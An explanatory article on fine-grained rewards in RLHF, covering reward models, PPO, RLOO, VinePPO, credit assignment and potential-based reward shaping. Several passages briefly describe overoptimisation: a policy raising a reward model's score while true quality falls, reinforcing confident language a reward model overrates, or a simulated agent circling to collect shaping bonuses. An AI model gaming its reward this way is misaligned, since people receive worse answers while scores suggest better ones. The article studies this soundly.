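# Fine-Grained Rewards in RLHF: Do They Improve Alignment, and How Can Ablations Tell?

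## How RLHF scores a response, and the argument for scoring its parts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. Most people can read two answers and pick the better one, even though nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. RLHF turns many of these choices into a training signal. The technique became widely known through ChatGPT, and the developers of later models, including Claude, Llama 2 and Llama 3, also used it (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

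Standard RLHF gives a whole response one score. If an answer has nine sound sentences and one invented fact, the score doesn't identify the invented fact. A fine-grained reward instead scores parts of the response, which can be tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time), phrases, sentences or steps of reasoning. Papers that introduce such a reward usually report a better model than RLHF with a single score. Working out which parts of a response caused its score is called credit assignment, and the problem extends well beyond RLHF. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counted 56 new credit-assignment methods between January 2024 and July 2026 for models that reason at length or act as agents.

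### From preferences to a reward model

Most later work follows the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The pairs are noisy because contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

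A reward model learns to predict these choices. It is itself a language model, except that it outputs one number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$. In the usual design, Lambert explains, that number comes from the model's internal state at the last token. The Bradley-Terry model connects the numbers to the choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

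$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to about 95%. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$, summed over all pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$.

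The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten to every score would change no predictions, so a score of 1.4 means nothing without other responses' scores for comparison. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The data also record only which response in each pair the contractor preferred, so if a contractor rejected a response because of its third sentence, the dataset doesn't include that reason.

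### The objective

The language model under training, known as the policy, now writes its own responses to fresh prompts, and the frozen reward model scores them. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy's starting point. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

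### What each token receives

Since a policy writes one token at a time, an update has to raise or lower the probability of individual tokens. Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that made RLHF popular, change the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The gradient is the change in parameters that makes token $y_t$ more likely after the prompt and the tokens before it. The weight $A_t$ sets the size of that change and whether it makes the token more or less likely. Much of the dispute over fine-grained rewards is about what number to use for $A_t$.

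Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which starts from a reward for every token. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write that reward out in full. For a response of $T$ tokens it is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

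This example leaves out the KL part for now. The prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response is "Sydney is the capital of Australia.", which is seven tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. The reward model scores the response at −1.4. This score and the critic's predictions below are invented for illustration.

| Token | Reward | Reward-to-go | Critic's prediction before the token | Advantage | One-step advantage |
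|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0 | −1.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 | −1.1 |
| is | 0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| the | 0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| capital | 0 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| of | 0 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Australia | 0 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| . | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |

Every token gets a reward of zero except the full stop, which gets −1.4 even though it isn't part of the mistake. PPO doesn't weight tokens by these rewards directly, though. It uses each token's reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from that token to the end. RLHF normally doesn't discount later rewards, so the reward-to-go is −1.4 at every position.

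The critic, another network, distinguishes between tokens by predicting how much reward is still to come, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The advantage is the reward-to-go minus that prediction. In the example, the critic predicted 0.5 from the prompt alone and −0.6 once the response had opened with "Sydney", so "Sydney" takes the heaviest penalty. The word "is" gets −0.8, even though the prediction did not change when the policy wrote it, because the response ended worse than the critic had predicted at that point. The one-step advantage avoids this by comparing the predictions just before and just after each token, but it relies much more heavily on the critic. PPO implementations usually blend the two calculations, which is called generalised advantage estimation. Its setting $\lambda$ runs from 0 (one step only) to 1 (the full reward-to-go), and Ivison and colleagues used 0.95.

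The critic trains alongside the policy, learning to predict the rewards-to go that the policy's responses earned. Ouyang and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues both initialised it from the reward model. PPO also limits each update by dropping a token from the gradient once its probability has moved more than a set proportion (20% for Ivison and colleagues) in the direction its advantage favours.

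Strictly speaking, the standard reward is nonzero at the early tokens, because PPO applies the KL penalty to each token. If the reference model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 and the policy gives it 0.6, then with the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Ivison and colleagues used, the penalty is $0.05 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.035. The same change on "Canberra" would produce the same penalty, because the penalty measures distance from the reference model, not quality. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) also note in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the term regularises training but gives no guidance on how to raise the reward model's score. When researchers in this field call the reward sparse, they mean the part that reflects quality.

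### Which RLHF is the baseline

"Standard RLHF" can mean PPO with a critic, but it can also mean a simpler family of methods based on REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the whole-response form for language models, which uses no critic. It multiplies the gradient of the entire response's log-probability by $R(x, y) - b(x)$, the response's reward minus a baseline for the prompt. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average score of the others as each response's baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

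Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage. If three other answers to the Australia question averaged 0.2, RLOO would assign −1.6 to every token, including "Sydney", "the" and the full stop. RLOO sums the KL penalty over the response and includes the total in the score, whereas GRPO typically keeps a separate per-token KL term in the loss.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the sampling of new responses. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, and scores a response by how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model does:

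$$s(x, y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Training then minimises $-\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_c) - s(x, y_r)\big)$, which is the reward model's loss again with $s$ where $r$ used to be.

The choice of algorithm changes the results. Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models with PPO and with DPO on the same five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average, 2.9 higher on coding and 2.5 lower on truthfulness. So if a fine-grained method beats "RLHF" by one point, that is little evidence of an improvement unless we know which algorithm the baseline used.

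The baselines also differ in how much credit assignment they already do, so an improvement over one doesn't show the same thing as an improvement over another. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares its token weights with GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit. Chan and colleagues built their method on PPO, whose critic already lets credit vary between tokens.

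### How finely a reward can divide a response

Methods differ in the size of the unit that gets its own reward:

- A token. Hu and colleagues keep GRPO's single advantage for the response but multiply it by a different weight at each token.
- A span, meaning a phrase or clause. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, use units smaller than a sentence for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text.
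- A sentence. Wu and colleagues use this size for factual errors. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, divide a response's score among its sentences and then, within each sentence, among its tokens.
- A step, one move in a chain of reasoning. Process reward models score a solution at the end of each step, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect.
- The whole response, as in standard RLHF. Some faults have no smaller location. Wu and colleagues score missing information once, at the end, since no sentence contains what the response left out.

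A longer response has more parts to tell apart. Zhang puts the typical response in early RLHF at about 500 tokens, and the solution to a hard competition mathematics problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more.

Methods that reward units of the same size can get their scores in different ways. Chen and colleagues reward sentences by splitting up a score that the reward model had already given to the whole response. Wu and colleagues also reward sentences, but in their question-answering experiments they asked people to mark which sentences contained errors.

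### The argument for finer rewards

Papers rarely lay out the full case for fine-grained rewards as a way to align models. Pieced together from their introductions, it has four premises:

1. One score per response limits training.
2. Finer rewards show which parts of the response deserve credit or blame.
3. The policy then optimises the reward better, whether that means faster, more stably or to a higher final score.
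4. A policy that optimises the reward better is a better-aligned model.

This chain of reasoning mixes claims about how well training runs, what information the reward contains, and how the finished model behaves. Evidence for one kind of claim does not automatically support another. For example, a reward curve that climbs faster does not show whether the answers became more honest.

Criticism of single scores appears in nearly every paper on fine-grained rewards. Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026) argue in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* that a single outcome reward assigns credit poorly on long tasks, making learning unstable and inefficient. In Chen and colleagues' account, one global signal has to be spread across many token decisions, which often produces high-variance gradients. Chan and colleagues point to reinforcement learning's long-standing trouble with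 sparse rewards, citing Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is notoriously hard to learn.

The argument for the second premise is that an overall preference does not indicate which part of a long text contains which error, as Wu and colleagues observe. Their sentence-level reward reduced toxic output faster than a whole-response reward did. One explanation they suggested is that it had located the toxic content. Other researchers use the reward model's internals to locate the parts that affect the score. Chan and colleagues use its attention weights, which record how strongly each token fed into the final score, and Hu and colleagues use its gradients.

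The benefit these papers claim most directly is better optimisation. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training and, in some cases, a better end point. Hu and colleagues report higher average reward than GRPO on held-out prompts in all four training settings. Chen and colleagues remark that much of this work implicitly assumes that finer credit assignment helps optimisation.

The last premise depends on what "aligned" means. Ouyang and colleagues count a model as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and their main measure is how often labellers prefer its answers. On that definition, the reward model stands in for the labellers, and the argument holds only if answers with higher reward scores are ones people would find more helpful, honest and harmless. Wu and colleagues reach the same conclusion more directly. They use separate reward models for false statements,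 irrelevant text and missing information, then measure whether each fault becomes less common in the trained policy's answers.

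## Whether one score per response is what limits RLHF

If a single score per response limits RLHF, then PPO, whose critic estimates credit for each token, should outperform methods that give every token in a response the same credit. More accurate credit should also improve PPO. On preference data, however, methods that gave every token the same credit matched or beat PPO. On mathematics problems, PPO improved a lot with better estimates of each step's value.

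### Treating the whole response as one action

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, questioned whether RLHF needs to treat each token as a separate decision. The reward model scores only finished responses, and writing a token only lengthens the text. So they treated the whole response as one action, with the episode ending after the policy responds to a prompt and receives a score.

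Their best-performing method was RLOO, whose baseline for each response is the average score of the others. For $k$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$, it changes the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response.

Leaving out a response's own score keeps the baseline independent of that response. The baseline then reduces noise without biasing the update, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's responses.

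Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. They also trained Llama-7B on the conversations. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with reference answers from the datasets, which gave these win rates:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Conversations (Pythia) | Conversations (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
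| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Per-token policy gradient with a critic | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO's 32-point lead over PPO on the Llama conversations is weaker evidence than it looks. PPO's answers there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses per prompt, which suggests PPO was poorly tuned. RLOO also benefited from using several responses per prompt.

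REINFORCE and the per-token policy gradient make a fairer comparison. Since the reward model's score comes at the end of the response, both methods use nearly the same return at every token. They differ mainly in what they subtract from it. REINFORCE subtracts a running average of past rewards, while the per-token method subtracts a critic's prediction for that point in the response. The per-token method did no better than REINFORCE on summaries and slightly worse on conversations.

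Ahmadian and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, the setting that controls how heavily PPO relies on the critic. The reward rose steadily as they moved $\lambda$ from 0 towards 1, where PPO relies on the critic least. These results could mean that token-level credit isn't worth having in RLHF, or that it is but the critics were too inaccurate to provide it.

### Replacing the critic with sampled continuations

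Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, measured the critic's accuracy directly and then trained without it. They used mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Their method estimates credit as follows:

1. The policy writes a solution, and a simple rule splits it into steps.
2. At each boundary between steps, the policy receives the partial solution again and writes nine fresh continuations.
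3. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer becomes the estimated value of that partial solution.
4. Each step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage.

If three of nine continuations from just before a step succeed and eight of nine from just after it succeed, the step earns 5/9, or about 0.56. The policy doesn't train on the extra continuations, which serve only to estimate values.

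Kazemnejad and colleagues checked PPO's critic against near-exact values, which they computed for each partial solution from 256 continuations. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and tested whether the critic scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did so barely more often than the 20% expected from guessing. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution.

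The standard diagnostic did not reveal the problem. The critic explained 70–90% of the variance in values, which normally indicates that a critic is working well. The figure was probably high because much of this variance is between easy and hard problems. A critic can learn which problems the policy usually solves without learning which of two next steps is better.

With sampled values, the 1.1-billion-parameter model RhoMath reached PPO's peak accuracy in a ninth of the steps and a third of the time. DeepSeekMath, with 7 billion parameters, needed about 36% of the steps and about two-thirds of the time. These times include the extra sampling, which lengthened each training step from 80 to 380 seconds for RhoMath and from 312 to 583 seconds for DeepSeekMath. VinePPO also reached higher final accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO on both datasets tested.

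Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute VinePPO's improvement over PPO to better value estimates, since they kept PPO's other settings. But by their own formulas, they also changed how the advantage is calculated. Their PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so PPO compared the final outcome with the critic's prediction, while VinePPO compares the value estimates just before and just after a step. Some of the gain could come from using this one-step advantage, which only makes sense when the estimates are good.

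Later results also indicate that an ordinary critic adds little. In a small comparison on arithmetic puzzles in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), PPO reached a reward of 0.567 and GRPO, which has no critic, reached 0.575. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO the dominant choice for training reasoning models. The popularity of methods without a critic shows that training can work without PPO's form of credit assignment. VinePPO's results suggest that more accurate credit assignment would still help, at least in mathematics.

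### Learning from outcomes and learning from steps

One score per response could also limit RLHF if it contained too little information to learn which steps were good, because even a perfect algorithm would then struggle. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that in some settings a single score contains enough.

They considered a fixed set of $n$ recorded attempts at a task. Each attempt has $H$ steps, and the data record only its total reward. The learner looks for a function that gives every step a reward, choosing the one whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then trains a policy as if those step rewards were real labels. With high probability, the error in the predicted reward of a policy is at most proportional to

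$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. $C$, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often the recorded attempts did.

A function might overrate a solution's first half by five points and underrate the second half by five, so that the errors cancel and the total is still right. Jia and colleagues' proof addresses this using different attempts that pass through the same midpoint. If many first halves lead to that midpoint and many second halves start from it, an error that varied between first halves would make the total wrong for some combinations.

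So learning from totals needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step labels, but the difference can still be large in practice. To keep the error bound constant, $n$ has to grow with $H^3$, so doubling the number of steps could require eight times as many attempts. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is a sum of step rewards, that the candidate functions include it, and that the data are already collected. Jia and colleagues proved a similar result for pairwise preferences, with an added factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

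Language models fit these assumptions poorly. When a model writes token by token, its state includes every token so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps is then essentially coverage of whole responses. If the new policy makes each of 100 particular tokens only 10% more likely, it makes the full sequence $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times more likely. Learning from step labels can need the same coverage, so step labels and whole-response scores remain comparable in the worst case, but the bound guarantees little for either.

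Jia and colleagues also proved that using the advantage function of any policy as the step reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas using the expected outcome after a step can favour a worse policy. This supports VinePPO's choice to credit a step with how much it changes the chance of success, rather than with the chance itself.

The case for single scores is weaker when the learner has to collect its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found an efficient algorithm for many such problems, including ones with preference feedback. But they constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from totals grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward at each step, it grows only with the square of that number.

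Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, derived an even larger advantage for token rewards. For a response of 20 tokens with two options each, their learner would have to try all $2^{20}$, or about a million, responses if it saw only total scores. With token rewards, it might need to try just 32, provided the strong model that defines the rewards gives some response a probability of at least 1/16. The figure of a million assumes that the learner can infer nothing about one response from the score of another. Reward models are useful because they generalise between responses, so the comparison greatly overstates the disadvantage of a single score.

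### How noise grows with length

These theorems are about how many scored attempts a learner needs. In RLHF, the policy can keep generating responses and the reward model can keep scoring them as long as compute is available, so in practice the noise in each update matters more than the number of attempts.

Suppose a response makes $n$ unrelated claims. Each is equally likely to be right, which adds 1 to the score, or wrong, which subtracts 1. The average score is 0, so a baseline of 0 is appropriate, and a method with one score per response gives every claim the same credit:

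$$A = c_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} c_i.$$

Claim 1 should receive credit $c_1$, and the sum is noise from unrelated claims. Each of those claims has variance 1, so the noise has variance $n-1$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n-1}$.

| Other claims in the response ($n-1$) | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that a correct claim gets negative credit | Responses needed to average the noise down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
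| 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 25% | 9 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 42% | 99 |
| 999 | 31.6 | 47% | 999 |

The update is still right on average, but the number of responses needed to estimate it grows in proportion to the number of other claims. Random reward-model error with variance $\sigma^2$ increases the variance of the noise in each claim's credit to $n - 1 + \sigma^2$.

Most words in a response aren't claims, and many have no effect on the score. These words still receive credit, though they add no noise to the credit for claim 1. Suppose the policy chooses between two interchangeable words, picking one with probability $p$, and the response's advantage is 1 or −1. The update then makes the chosen word more or less likely, even though the choice didn't affect the score. These changes average zero, but each has a variance of $p(1-p)$ when measured on the log-odds of the choice.

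With 499 irrelevant words at $p = 0.5$, the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 11, while a decisive fifty-fifty choice receives a useful push of 0.5. If $p$ is 0.99 for each irrelevant word, the standard deviation falls to about 2.2. A long response therefore creates much less noise when the policy already assigns high probability to most of its words.

### Why the experiments disagree

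Length accounts for part of the difference. The conversational answers in *Back to Basics* averaged about 40 to 60 tokens for most of the reinforcement-learning methods, while VinePPO's solutions could be up to 1,024 tokens long. For DeepSeekMath, VinePPO's lead was narrower on grade-school problems, which have shorter solutions but are also easier. Chan and colleagues tested how response length affects their own attention-based method. Zhang describes equal credit for every token as crude but workable for shorter responses, and expects more trouble with agents. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged 64 turns and about 131,000 tokens per task.

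The share of the response that affects the outcome is just as important. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most solution steps barely changed the chance of success. In one eight-step solution about the vertex of a parabola, the two steps that completed the square raised that chance by 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six didn't change it. In another problem, a single wrong substitution lowered it by 0.6, and no other step had any effect. One score per solution would have given every step in a solution the same reward or penalty.

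Labellers often reward qualities that are spread across the whole response. If they prefer an answer because it is polite throughout, the score applies fairly well to most of its sentences. The calculation above assumed unrelated claims, and the noise is smaller when the parts of a response are good or bad together. An invented fact in an otherwise sound answer is much more like the wrong substitution, because the error is in one place.

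Ahmadian and colleagues argue that REINFORCE seemed too noisy for language because earlier experiments started from random or weak models, while RLHF starts from a capable model that puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Consistent with this, PPO's limit on large updates took effect less than 5% of the time in their runs, and removing it did no harm. However, the mathematics models had also been pretrained and fine-tuned, so better credit assignment can still help when the starting model is strong.

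Finally, the rewards differ in reliability. A program can check a mathematical answer, so credit estimated from many continuations converges on the true value. A reward model makes mistakes. Ahmadian and colleagues simulated random mistakes by adding noise to its scores, and RLOO was much more robust to them than RAFT, which trains only on the best-scoring response. Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with because taking more samples doesn't average them out. If a reward model overrates confident language, accurate credit assignment will identify the confident phrases and reinforce them more efficiently. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study this kind of overoptimisation.

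### Tests on preference data

Zhong and colleagues tested the premise on preferences more directly in a 2025 revision of their paper. They first trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. They then based each token's reward on how much more likely the DPO model made that token than the reference model did, and used PPO to train a new policy on these rewards. A small reward model added a score for the whole response at the end.

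For the comparison that matters here, they kept the token rewards but changed when PPO received them. It got them at each token, added up at the end of each sentence, or added up at the end of the response. LLM judges scored the results on two benchmarks, with adjustments for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard:

| When PPO received the rewards | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
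| At each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| At the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |

This is good evidence that delaying a reward can hurt PPO on preference data too. It is better evidence than the paper's headline comparison, in which token rewards beat standard PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, because the standard PPO run used a different and larger reward model. But all three versions used PPO. Zhong and colleagues didn't include RLOO, which has no critic and did better than PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. Part of the loss from late rewards may therefore come from PPO's critic and not from single scores in general. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still uses RLOO as the baseline for its RLHF experiments.

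There is also evidence that the choice of reward model can hold back training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes PPO runs with 17 reward models, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The best run beat the closest comparable DPO model. Performance fell significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy if they started from a different model than the policy. Changing the reward model could therefore make the difference between a good run and a poor one in these experiments, even though how finely it scored each response stayed the same.

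## Moving a reward versus adding information

Suppose a reward model gives a four-sentence answer a score of 6, and the third sentence is false. One method could split the score into 2, 2, 0 and 2, with the 0 going to the false sentence. Another could ask a person to mark the false sentence and take 3 points off for it. Both rewards are fine-grained, but only the deduction changes the answer's total. It lowers the total from 6 to 3, so a truthful answer with a score of 5 now ranks higher.

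Redistribution splits an existing score, while local labels are judgements about particular parts of a response. The two can improve a model in different ways, so evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the other does.

### What each kind of reward can change

Redistribution can make training faster or steadier and help the policy reach a higher reward-model score in the same number of steps, but it can't correct the reward model's errors. If the reward model gives an honest answer and a confident fabrication the same score, their totals will be the same after any redistribution.

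Chan and colleagues say that their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), extracts information that standard RLHF wastes. This is true in the limited sense that the attention weights are new to the training algorithm. But the weights come from a reward model that learned only from whole-response preferences, so they contain no additional human judgement.

Local labels can change which response is best. A policy trained on them could become more truthful even without better optimisation, or worse if the labels are carelessly made or cover only some of what people want. The new information also doesn't have to be applied at a particular token. In the example, training could subtract the 3 points at the end of the answer, which would add the person's judgement while keeping the usual placement of the reward.

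Learning rewards for parts of a response from only whole-response preferences falls between moving a reward and adding information. The idea is older than RLHF. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes methods that fit a reward to every step of a task so that the sums match the recorded totals. With preference data, the sums have to predict which response people chose. If a bad phrase appears in many rejected responses and few chosen ones, the fit will tend to give it a low reward, even though nobody has marked it.

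An ordinary reward model could learn the same pattern from the same data. The two models would still generalise differently, so they would usually give a new response different total rewards and might rank different responses highest. An experiment that replaces one with the other therefore changes both the reward model and where in the response the reward is placed.

Some methods both add information and redistribute reward. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts with a reward for each reasoning step, then gives more of it to tokens with more influence on that reward. The step rewards can contain judgements that a score for the final answer lacks, but weighting the tokens within a step adds no further judgement about whether the step is right.

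### What follows from keeping the total

Let $r_1, \dots, r_T$ be the rewards that a redistribution gives to the tokens of a response. If they add up to $r(x,y)$ for every response, then for every policy $\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The objective is unchanged, so the ranking of policies is also unchanged. This holds however the method chooses the shares, even at random.

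Moving a reward within a response leaves the response's total reward unchanged only if rewards are undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 200-token response counts for only 14% as much as the same reward at the first token, so moving it earlier would change the total. RLHF normally avoids this problem by not discounting.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) developed this argument for reinforcement learning in general. It calls two problems return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. Such problems have the same optimal policies. The method trains a recurrent neural network to predict an episode's total reward at every step, and rewards each step by the change in the prediction. A correction at the end of the episode makes up for any remaining error. PPO with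 RUDDER finished with a higher average score than PPO alone on 29 of 52 Atari games and a lower one on the other 23.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also worked out that in an ideal redistribution, the expected reward still to come is zero after every step. This happens when each step's average reward equals the expected total reward after the step minus the expected total before it. VinePPO estimates the same difference from sampled continuations.

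Redistributing a reward helps by reducing noise. Suppose we reward each of the $n$ unrelated claims in the earlier example with its own contribution to the score. The reward-to-go for claim $i$ then excludes earlier claims, so its noise comes from the $n-i$ later claims instead of all $n-1$ others. On average, this halves the variance of the noise. Using only the reward at the claim itself would remove the remaining noise.

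In general, though, ignoring later rewards biases the gradient by leaving out a token's effect on what comes later, as *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows. Ignoring them is safe with an ideal redistribution because each step's reward already includes that step's expected effect on the final score.

Return-equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but a particular algorithm won't necessarily find it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues infer that even non-optimal redistributions "ensure correct learning", which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. Potential-based shaping supports a stronger conclusion about the updates, but only if the rewards meet a condition.

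### Potential-based shaping

Shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning, and it can easily backfire. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on the theorem discussed below, gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction makes riding in circles earn more points than reaching the goal. In a similar case from a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle circled its starting point.

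The remedy is to take the bonus back when the cyclist loses the progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and added

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any choice of $\Phi$. They also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every problem, although some are safe in particular ones.

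Without discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel in the sum. If the potential is zero at the end, the total changes only by $-\Phi(s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the starting state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) stresses that the potential must also be zero when training cuts an episode short. In RLHF, that includes responses that hit the length limit.

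For a language model, $s_t$ consists of the prompt and all the tokens before $y_t$. A potential is therefore a score for an unfinished response that depends only on the text so far. A redistribution meets this condition if each token's reward depends only on the text up to and including that token. The potential can then be the sum of the rewards so far. It resets to zero at the end of the response, when the shaping also removes the original score.

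*RED* (2024) has this form. It runs the reward model on the response so far and rewards each token by the change in the score. If the reward model scored the Australia prompt alone at 0.5 and the prompt with "Sydney" at −0.6, "Sydney" would receive −1.1. The rewards add up to the final score minus the prompt's score, and the prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt. Wu and colleagues' detoxification reward also has this form, since it scores each sentence by how much the sentence changes the toxicity of the text so far.

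Such shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. If $G_t$ is the original reward-to-go at token $t$, the shaped version is

$$G'_t = G_t + \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] + \dots + \big[0 - \Phi(s_T)\big] = G_t - \Phi(s_t).$$

The difference, $\Phi(s_t)$, is already fixed when the policy chooses token $t$, so it acts like a baseline. Its average effect on the gradient is

$$\Phi(s_t)\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t) = \Phi(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t) = 0,$$

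because the probabilities of all possible next tokens $a$ always sum to 1. Shaping can reduce the noise around the average gradient, or increase it if the potential is poorly chosen, but the average stays the same.

Shaping also adds nothing when the critic is perfect. If $V(s_t)$ is the true expected reward-to-go, shaping changes it to $V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)$. The advantage becomes

$$\big[G_t - \Phi(s_t)\big] - \big[V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = G_t - V(s_t),$$

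which is identical to the original for every response, not just on average. The same cancellation occurs in the one-step advantage, and therefore in generalised advantage estimation at any $\lambda$. This sort of redistribution can only help because real critics make mistakes.

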